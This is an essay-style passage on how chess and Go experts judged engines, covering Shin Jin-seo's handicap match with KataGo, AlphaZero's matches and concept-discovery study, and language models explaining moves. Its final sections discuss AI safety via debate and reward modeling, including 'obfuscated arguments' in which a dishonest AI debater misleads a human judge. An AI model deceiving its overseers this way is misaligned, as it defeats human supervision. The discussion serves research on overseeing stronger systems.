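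Among amateurs, tension falls steadily as players improve, because beginners start fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind, so higher tension is not simply a sign of greater skill. Tournament engines play further from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often, but professionals since 2016 have moved slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also tested artificial games that reproduced the engines' spacing without any reading ahead. These games had low tension, so the spacing alone does not produce high tension.

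### The engine as teacher and examiner

A serious weakness of all these measurements of quality is that researchers used engines to grade professionals who had learned from engines. For example, if KataGo wrongly rates one joseki two percentage points above another that is just as good, players who study with KataGo will switch to the higher-rated one, and their scores will rise although they play no better.

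In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an engine during an online tournament game and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the player's average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points in that game, compared with 2.35 in 51 other games. They present this as support for their measure. The result shows that the measure detects help from an engine, but a measure of mere resemblance to engines would have detected it too.

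Scoring with a different engine answers part of the objection. Scores rose whether the researchers used Leela Zero or KataGo, so the result does not depend on one program. Cerioli and colleagues also compared the two engines' predictions of who would own each empty point in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games with professionals. The correlations were mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and even where the engines differed most, they broadly agreed about which groups were alive. But both programs misjudged encircled rings of stones. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that KataGo may score engines of similar design too generously.

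Better evidence has to come from game results, which no engine decides. Shin, Kim and Kim found that winners' moves scored better than losers'. This would be unlikely if the engines' preferences were arbitrary, so the scores measure something that helps people win.

Results between professionals cannot show whether the whole profession has improved, because one professional's win is another's loss however strong they both become. Games against an opponent outside the profession can be a better measure, as long as the handicap gives both sides a chance of winning.

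### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, marking ten years since Lee Sedol's games with AlphaGo. He took Black and started each game with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds and did not calculate during his turns. According to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item, KataGo ran on four gaming graphics cards.

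| Game | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | 290 or 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Few people expected Shin to win the match, since KataGo had been beating professionals overwhelmingly at a two-stone handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap that observers would have considered one win a success. Shin said he had aimed to win all three games, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be hard. 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) reports that his win on 19 July was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, even with two stones.

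Most professionals wrongly expected Lee to win in 2016, but this time the forecasters underestimated the human. They had far more evidence about the engine than Lee's supporters had, but little about how the world's best player would do with five hours to think and a plan made for that engine.

In the second game, Shin planned to keep the lead he started with. He chose a long, complicated joseki that fills a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening, but he said the pressure grew in the middle game and at one point he thought he was going to lose. DoNews gives his lowest win probability as 89%. If that is right, he was much more worried than the engine's estimate justified, though the estimate was based on an engine playing the rest of the game for him.

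He avoided large fights again in the third game. On move 80 he attacked, built a large area from the top of the board into the centre, and turned it into territory. According to 羊城晚报, players are this cautious because when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, they can be almost certain it has already prepared an answer. Commentators in Seoul made the same assumption, so they were slow to recognise AlphaGo's real mistakes.

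Some headlines were misleading because they left out the two-stone handicap. Examples are PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, which describes Shin as surpassing AI. The same result without a handicap would have meant that the best human had caught up with the best public engine.

KataGo was still far stronger than Shin. 观察者网 reported that his handicap stones gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% win probability at the start of the third game. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about seven points on him during the game. If he started the second game with a similar lead, KataGo gained about 14 points in that one. In the first game, it overcame the whole handicap. These numbers are only a rough guide to the difference in strength, because players who are ahead give up points for safety and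 players who are behind take risks.

Shin's match offers some evidence, independent of engine scores, that top professionals have improved. In January 2018, professionals won only about 12% of their two-stone games against Fine Art. A player with that chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 4% of the time. The comparison is loose because not all of Fine Art's opponents were as strong as Shin, who may already have had a better chance than most of them in 2018.

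Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin's true chance of winning with two stones were only 25% per game, he would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. The results suggest two stones gave him a reasonable chance at these time limits. With more than 20 seconds a move, KataGo would presumably play better, and he might need a third stone.

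## Chess grandmasters, daily engine analysis and AlphaZero

Chess players had strong engines on their home computers about twenty years before Go players did, and published verdicts became much easier to overturn. In 1997 IBM's team used Deep Blue to check the draw that Kasparov had missed in game 2. Players can now check any game or line in an old book the same way at home.

### Two decades of checking with engines

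In his 2010 article in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that players who train with engines had become almost as free of dogma as the machines. These players judged a move by whether it worked, not by how it looked. They no longer treated a rule such as keeping the rook beside the king as decisive if the engine had a line that broke it.

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci scored more than 11 million moves to measure how much elite players gained from engines. Move quality rose steadily over four decades, without a jump when strong engines reached home computers in the late 1990s or when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. In the Go research the paper summarises, professionals improved sharply within two years of getting engines. Timing may explain the difference, since chess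 engines improved gradually while players were using them, whereas Go professionals got a superhuman engine almost at once. Engines alone can't account for the steady rise in chess, since game databases and online play spread over the same years.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes a recent interview in which Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said that people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". A grandmaster who dislikes an engine's move today usually assumes that the engine has an answer to every objection.

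An engine's evaluation can be correct but of little use to a player during a game. Suppose a position is winning only if White finds eight exact moves in a row. A player who finds each move 80% of the time will find all eight about 17% of the time. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for this reason. According to *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), even elite grandmasters spend hours turning an engine's play into explanations and plans they can use.

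### AlphaZero's two matches with Stockfish

The December 2017 preprint introducing AlphaZero reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish 8. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not spend extra time on hard decisions, and it had too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. The version was also a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little credit because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised hardware.

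DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, published in *Science*.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | one minute a move | three hours each, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

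AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%. The standard formula for chess ratings converts a score s, counting a draw as half a win, into a lead:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, so its lead fell from about 100 rating points to about 50. The conditions of the first match had probably made it look better than it was. It was still clearly the stronger program on the machines used in the second match, where it won 155 games and lost 6. Nakamura's objection still partly holds, because there is no exact way to match a chip built for neural networks with an ordinary processor.

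Grandmasters were more interested in how AlphaZero won. Kasparov wrote in an editorial for Science that it prioritized active pieces over material, and he was pleased that its style was so much like his own. Unlike the machines he had prepared for in 1997, AlphaZero repeatedly gave up pawns and pieces for activity that brought an advantage only much later. The Norwegian grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer described this style as insane attacking chess with deep positional understanding.

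Kasparov added that AlphaZero's style reflected the truth about chess, since the program had taught itself and had not inherited its programmers' prejudices. That claim is too strong, because self-play can leave a program with blind spots of its own. The Go program KataGo, for example, can misjudge the safety of its ring-shaped groups when they are encircled.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan examined AlphaZero's games in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. They picked out a habit, the "march of the rook's pawn", which Press and Golubev (2026) describe in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. When the opponent's king had castled on the kingside, AlphaZero often pushed its pawn on the edge of the board as far as h6. There the pawn takes a square away from the king, which may matter only much later, when an attack begins.

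A player can copy that advance without knowing how AlphaZero evaluates it, and some evidently tried. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play. But Bilalić, Graf and Vaci found no significant effect of neural-network engines on the quality of the best players' moves. They didn't measure style, so players may have pushed more rook's pawns without playing better. AlphaZero's own influence is also hard to isolate, because Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind, was soon available to everyone, and Stockfish later adopted a neural network for its evaluations.

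### Finding ideas inside the network

Sadler and Regan learned from AlphaZero by reading its games, so they were most likely to notice ideas they could already put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford instead searched inside the network for chess ideas that people do not have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They reported this work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which PNAS published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

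McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. But the layers of a network closest to its choice of move may look less human. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

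When AlphaZero looks at a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number. The weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present:

v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

They find the weights as follows:

1. They let AlphaZero search from a position, then take the line of play it prefers and a line it considered but rated lower.
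2. They look for weights that make v·z higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the other line. If the plan works by avoiding something, they look for weights that make it lower.
3. They add further comparisons with inferior lines that branch off later.
4. Among all the weights that pass, they choose those with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …, which sets most of them to zero.

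The resulting concept depends on a small part of the network's activity and separates the plan AlphaZero chose from plans it did not choose. To find knowledge that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so many of these choices were difficult even for a superhuman program.

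This method produces many useless concepts, such as ones that apply to a single position, so the researchers first kept only those that AlphaZero could teach to another program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on the concept improved faster. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

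The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns of activity in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

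The novelty filter is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It identifies patterns that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but grandmasters may understand an idea and still avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a person. The two sets of games also differed only modestly overall. In the layer that supplied many of the concepts, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

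### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one puzzle from the study, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further, to g5. Black then attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop drops back to e3. White has the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black has made an extra pawn move, apparently without giving anything up.

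The reason becomes clear four moves later, when White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then continues developing pieces, with no immediate checkmate or win of material. White is better in that position if Black's pawn is on h6, where it leaves the king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

Once a grandmaster has seen this line, the bishop move makes sense, much as Kasparov's draw did after his team showed it to him. The general idea is harder to identify. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads, several moves later, to a pawn sacrifice directly in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces, but admit it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. They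 also compared it with concepts that people had already named and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. Roycroft's masters reached roughly the same point, since they recognized the parts but had no rule for combining them.

The grandmaster who studied the queen move called it useful but called the later pawn advance "not natural". In another puzzle, most players would continue an attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. In other comments, AlphaZero's ideas were called clever, very interesting and hard to spot.

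The preprint also quotes a grandmaster calling a move "practically definitely a wrong move". Chess players often use "practically" to mean in a real game against a human opponent, so the grandmaster may not have meant that AlphaZero had miscalculated. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero is trained to play the best move, while people also exploit an opponent's fatigue or shortage of time.

### How the four grandmasters did

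The four participants had all held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues name them in the preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, but do not reveal who got which score.

Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

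| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this figure a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With that split and a total gain of 11 puzzles, a standard error calculated directly from the 13 changes would be at least about 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to be chance, but much less certain than it would be with the published figure.

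The cause of the improvement is less clear. The grandmasters may have learned from the first batch of answers that these puzzles have strange solutions. A player who then looks for odd moves instead of natural ones will score better without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for hidden ideas anyway. That reply seems weak for the first grandmaster, who got nothing right in the first round.

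The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then solved the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with their computer student, so they could separate learning a concept from general exposure to a stronger player, but they could not do this for the grandmasters. Because grandmasters' time is scarce, the researchers chose to use it to test more concepts. They call the result a proof of concept.

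The scoring has the same weakness as the studies of Go professionals, because AlphaZero supplied both the teaching material and the correct answers. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength got no credit. AlphaZero's choices are usually good because it is so much stronger than any person, but the study selected positions on which two versions of the program disagreed.

The lesson consisted only of moves. The researchers left out verbal explanations because the explanations might have been wrong. Grandmasters had to work out for themselves why the moves were good, as Roycroft had with the database, and they could not try a different move and see AlphaZero's reply. Schut and colleagues suggest adding that option in future work. It would let a doubtful grandmaster test an objection directly, as Go players began to do when they got their own engines.

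### Language models that explain engine moves

In 2024 the International Computer Games Association ended its world championship for chess programs after fifty years, because stronger engines no longer had research value. Several groups have since tried to get explanations from language models, which write fluently about chess but often make false claims.

Hebbar and colleagues checked chess commentary by splitting it into small claims and testing each with chess software. One commentary described a queen move as centralising the queen, attacking a bishop and preparing an advance down an open line. The queen was in the centre, but it did not attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the line. The researchers gave six models 325 positions, each with a move to explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable claims wrong on its own and 9.2% wrong with access to an engine and other chess tools.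 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 10.8% wrong on its own and 7.5% with the tools.

Without an engine, the models also had trouble telling good moves from bad ones. Of 265 moves, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39, but its published score implies that only five of those were bad, and a random choice would have caught about six. With an engine it caught all 41, though only by repeating the engine's verdicts. Its explanations mentioned 44% of the ideas that expert annotators had considered important, about the same as without the engine. The best result for any model was 61%.

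Readers who cannot check the moves may miss the errors, and so may another AI. Hebbar and colleagues identified 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. An earlier grading system, which relies on a language model's ratings, scored 40% of these highly for relevance. Their own tool-assisted grader is better, but it accepted about a fifth of a small set of claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong, so the true error rates may be higher than the published ones.

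Making the explainer a stronger player does not ensure that its explanations are accurate. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero, then trained it repeatedly on explanations that combined its own analyses of several candidate moves. The resulting model, QUEEN, reached an estimated rating of 2697 on the Lichess website, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. But QUEEN scored only 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, against 3.61 for Sol, and it sometimes described tactical patterns that were not on the board. Sol did the grading, so its own score may be inflated, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge QUEEN's weakness and explain that false patterns can pass from one round of training to the next.

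An explanation can also be true without explaining why a move is better. Press and Golubev showed models positions that arose after an engine's best move and after a weaker one, and asked for an idea that separated them. A model might point out that Black has a pawn on d6. This may be true of every good position it saw and false of every bad one, yet have nothing to do with why White is better. The researchers therefore tested each idea on 24 new positions in three groups of eight. In one group, the player had started with the best move but later lost the advantage. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

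Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when Press and Golubev asked it directly. They then had models build a stock of general ideas, keeping those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose from that stock to explain each move. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the best of eight models. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the percentages are hard to interpret on their own because a rule that answered yes or no at random would average about 35%. Poor explanations score far below this because they tend to describe something that all the similar boards share, and so fail one group completely.

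Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred the new method in 60% of 232 choices, with a margin of error that just includes an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Strong players evidently differ about what makes a good explanation, which limits how well their judgments can measure an explanation's quality. Press and Golubev also say that their test does not show whether an idea influenced the engine's own choice.

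Cui and colleagues measured whether a description helped people play, rather than asking for their opinions. They gave 30 university students chess puzzles with no help, with the solution text from a chess book, or with a description by OpenAI's o3 model, which had been given the engine's best moves and replies. An engine then estimated the student's win probability from the final position. When the opponent played the expected replies, students averaged 45% without help, 57% with the book and 60% with o3's description. Perfect play would have reached 72%. When the opponent chose whichever of three replies gave the student the most trouble, students averaged 44% without help, 53% with the book and 51% with o3's description.

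Both kinds of text clearly helped, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation among students. The descriptions worked largely because they named specific moves. In a separate test with o3 as the player, giving it only the names of the relevant concepts, such as a fork, did not improve its play. The students also used each description in the puzzle it was written for, so the experiment does not show whether they could apply the idea to a new position, as Schut and colleagues asked their grandmasters to do.

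## What results and engine analysis could correct

Chess and Go experts have misjudged engines in both directions, and different kinds of evidence changed their minds.

| Case | First judgement | Direction of the error | What corrected it | How long it took | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook, 1978 | An easy win | Underrated the difficulty | Failed attempts against Belle | One game; Browne won 11 days later | How to find the fastest win |
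| Two bishops against a knight, 1851 | A draw from the corner formation | Underrated the bishops | Thompson's database | 132 years | A stretch of about 23 moves |
| Deep Blue's bishop move, 1997 | Too good for a machine | Underrated the machine | Logs and later engines | 20 years for Kasparov | Little |
| AlphaGo before Seoul, 2016 | Lee Sedol would win | Underrated AlphaGo | The match | Six weeks | How much AlphaGo had improved |
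| Move 37, 2016 | Strange, perhaps a mistake | Underrated the move | The rest of the game, then KataGo | Hours, then three and a half years | What a push at Q10 would have led to |
| Lee's wedge, 2016 | A brilliant winning move | Overrated the move | Reading the replies, then engines | A day for Redmond | Its exact value |
| AlphaGo's moves after the wedge, 2016 | Possibly a deep plan | Overrated the moves | AlphaGo's falling estimate | Part of one game | Why AlphaGo misread the wedge |
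| Early corner invasion, before 2017 | A terrible trade | Underrated the move | AlphaGo's example, reading, engines | Months | How much the outside wall is worth |
| KataGo's encircled rings, 2019 | A certain win for KataGo | Overrated KataGo | A program trained to beat it | About three years | Why the repairs don't generalise |
| AlphaZero's chess puzzles, 2023 | Other moves looked better | Underrated the moves | AlphaZero's continuations | One study session | What the puzzles for a concept had in common |
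| Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026 | Shin would lose, even with two stones | Underrated Shin | The match | Five days | The exact gap in strength |

Results alone corrected the experts in only three of these cases: Browne's ending and the forecasts for the 2016 and 2026 matches. In all three, the experts had misjudged how well somebody would play. Experts changed their minds about particular moves when they could follow a continuation, look up the answer or consult a stronger engine.

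How long experts took to change their judgments depended mostly on when the evidence became available, not on how stubborn they were. Roycroft gave up a verdict from 1851 as soon as he saw the winning line. Kasparov is the clearest exception, since he remained suspicious for years after IBM published the logs.

Many of these cases are well known because experts were wrong, while many correct judgements by commentators attracted no attention. The cases are therefore no basis for estimating how often experts misjudge engines.

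### How little one result says

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. If two players are equally strong and no game is drawn, a given player wins at least four games out of five with probability (5 + 1)/2⁵, or about 19%. The score was therefore only modest evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee rather than equal to him. It was much stronger evidence against the forecasts, because a program with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five only about once in 2,200 matches.

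AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins are stronger evidence of its playing strength. If p is the human's chance of winning each game and the games are independent, AlphaGo wins all 60 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so with 95% confidence p was below about 5%. On the chess rating scale, that is a lead of at least 500 points for AlphaGo. The limit applies to fast games against that group of opponents, and doesn't show whether any particular move was good.

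Measuring the value of a single move from results takes far more games. Suppose a new corner move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The usual formula for the number of games needed with each alternative is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 52% win rate takes about 9,800 games with the new move and another 9,800 with the old one. That many games gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

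For their 2020 study of professional Go, Shin and colleagues collected 30,995 matches between 357 Korean players over at least six years. The test would need nearly two-thirds of those matches, and each one would have to contain one of the two moves in a comparable position. An improvement of two percentage points is also not small, since half of the professional moves in that study lost less than 1.7 points.

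In the same study, winning was only weakly related to the quality of individual moves. Shin and colleagues used the engine Leela Zero to score almost a million moves from the first 150 of each game. Winners lost an average of 3.43 percentage points of win probability per move, and losers lost 3.88. The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is very small, at 0.084 standard deviations. Their rank test implies that a random move by a winner is better than a random move by a loser about 53% of the time.

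Such small differences can still decide a game. Each side plays 75 of the first 150 moves, and losing an extra 0.45 points on each would add up to about 34 points. The result reflects that total, but a player who knows only the result can't tell which moves contributed to it.

### What engine analysis adds, and why anyone should trust it

A game record shows only the move played in each position. An engine can estimate what would have happened after another move, so a player gets a separate judgement on every decision. Someone who loses after 200 moves may have misjudged the position at move 40 or blundered at move 160, and can usually tell which from the engine's estimates. Shin and colleagues add that players can compare their own assessment of a position with the engine's and learn whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

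Engine analysis also lets players use results that no person could collect. KataGo learned to estimate win probability from the outcomes of millions of games it played against itself. When a professional uses it to evaluate a corner move, the estimate is based on far more games than the 9,800 in the calculation above, although few of those games will have contained exactly the same position.

A professional cannot check most of these estimates without a stronger player, and no stronger human exists. The main reason to believe them is that engines beat people, and a few dozen games can show that one player is much stronger than another. Players who trust an engine because of its overall record then also trust its evaluation of a particular move.

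That step is usually safe in positions like those that arise in ordinary games, but it can fail elsewhere. KataGo had an excellent record, yet it gave itself a 99% chance of winning in lost positions with encircled rings. The error also showed in the results, because an opponent kept winning those games.

Endgame databases are exact, so chess players don't need a playing record to trust them, even in a position unlike any they have seen. It would be unwise to trust an engine in such a position.

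### Judging a move by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated an experiment that Baron and Hershey published in 1988. The original had 20 participants, and the new version had 692, recruited online. In medical scenarios, participants rated the same decisions more favorably when the decisions had succeeded than when they had failed.

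In the new version, different people judged the successes and the failures, so nobody could notice an inconsistency in their own ratings. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a stricter design, in which the same people rate ten decisions and then rate them again a week later with different outcomes. The bias also appears in such designs but tends to be smaller.

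Outcome bias can still be large. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 people rated parents' decisions that had good or bad outcomes, and the ratings for the two differed by 1.69 standard deviations. This figure is not comparable with the 0.084 for Go moves, because it is measured against the spread of within-person differences. The sample was also very small.

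A spectator can reasonably think better of a Go move after a win, because the spectator does not know how good the move was and the result is weak evidence about it. Only people who already know everything relevant about a decision have no reason to change their rating when they hear the outcome. Spectators go wrong when they give the result too much weight. In the earlier example, AlphaGo's victory justified raising the probability that move 37 was good from 50% to about 53%, but much of the praise implied a far larger increase.

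Outcome bias probably contributed to the praise for move 37 and for Lee's wedge, since spectators admired both moves more once the player had won. But nobody measured the bias, and spectators had also seen how each game continued, which may have changed their opinions too. A test would show professionals the game up to the disputed move, tell half that the player won and half that the player lost, and ask them all to rate the move. Michael Redmond came close to showing that he was free of this bias when he decided that the wedge did not work, even though Lee had won with it.

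### Accepting, predicting and understanding

Experts can accept that an engine was right without being able to predict its next choice, and can predict its choices without understanding the reasons, so researchers need to test acceptance, prediction and understanding separately. They can test acceptance by asking the expert whether the engine was right, and prediction by asking what it would play in new positions. A good test of understanding is whether the expert can state a rule that works for somebody else and say where it stops working.

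Roycroft accepted the database's result for the two-bishop ending but only partly learned to play it. After four chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's puzzles, they matched its answers more often, but even the researchers could not say exactly what some of the puzzles had in common. The correction was most complete for the early corner invasion, because Go professionals could also explain why it worked.

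Prediction without understanding tends to fail when the position changes. This happened to Go players who memorised engine sequences, and to KataGo after it was trained on encircled rings.

An expert may also understand a strategy and choose not to follow it. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Meta's program Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, which left the country's western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, explained that this worked because most French players saw no threat in a German fleet and did not attack. He suspects that experienced players would get better average results by copying the whole opening, but he does not play it himself, saying "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

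More results would not settle this disagreement, because Zijlstra already accepts the existing ones but prefers consistent results to the best average. The objection that some of AlphaZero's chess moves were wrong "practically" may have come from a similar preference.

Poker players copied a strategy they had once dismissed. In 2017 the program Libratus beat leading professionals while sometimes betting many times the amount already in the pot. The professionals lost even though the Libratus team gave them a list of all the program's hands at the end of each day. According to Noam Brown, who led the project, good players had avoided such large bets because they associated them with bad players. These bets have since become much more popular among top players. Go teachers had a similar reason to dislike the early corner invasion, which mostly beginners played.

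### Debate and the novice judge

Several AI researchers have used Go to argue about how people should supervise systems that outperform them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) does this most directly. It proposes that two AI systems argue about a question in short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Its central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

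If AlphaZero recommends a Go move, a novice cannot judge it. But another copy of AlphaZero can propose a reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues argue that one such line of play is enough if both players are strong. A move's strength depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but each player picks the continuation that is hardest for the other, so the ones they leave out should not change the result.

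They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can make only simple checks, and q the question. The first debater wins if

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the statements in order. If the judge answers alone, the method covers only P, the problems that can be solved quickly. With one statement to check, it covers NP, the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

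Irving and colleagues tried a small version with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a program to act as judge, and it correctly recognised a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then named different digits, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. With three pixels from each, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one digit in advance.

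The paper's claims about Go are mostly careful. It notes that an amateur can easily see who won but will find it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even afterwards. It also says that an amateur who watches one game between two professionals can conclude that the winner is probably better. This is true, but one game is weak evidence. If the better player wins 60% of the time and the amateur has no other information, there is only a 60% chance that the winner is the better player.

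The history of Go suggests a more serious difficulty, which is that a played-out line is reliable only if both sides find the important replies. Lee's wedge won because AlphaGo missed the best answer, so a novice judging by that one line would have wrongly concluded that the move was sound. Using equally strong debaters does not help if they miss the same moves. Two copies of an old version of KataGo, for example, could debate a position with an encircled ring of stones without either trying to capture it.

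Critics of debate usually raise another objection, which is probably the best one because it attacks the central claim. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can say with confidence where. A Go player in that situation can keep playing until the score shows who was right, but a debate about medicine or economics has no such ending. The paper argues that debate could still be useful if judges knew when to be unsure, even if it could not settle every question.

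Experiments on whether debate helps human judges have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts two experiments that used the same set of reading questions. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not make judges more accurate, but in a 2023 experiment it did. The judges in the 2023 experiment could not read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Debate may therefore help most when the judge knows much less than the debaters, as a novice does in Go.

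### Rewarding outcomes instead of moves

Most useful tasks have no score, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes having a user rate what an AI system does and training a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The system then learns from the reward model's predictions, much as AlphaGo learned from wins and losses.

A teacher who shows a program how to play Go has to know which moves win games, which is the problem of credit assignment. A user who only rates outcomes can leave that problem to the program. Training a program on these ratings assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Go supports this assumption only at the end of the game. Three hours into AlphaGo's first game in Seoul, professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

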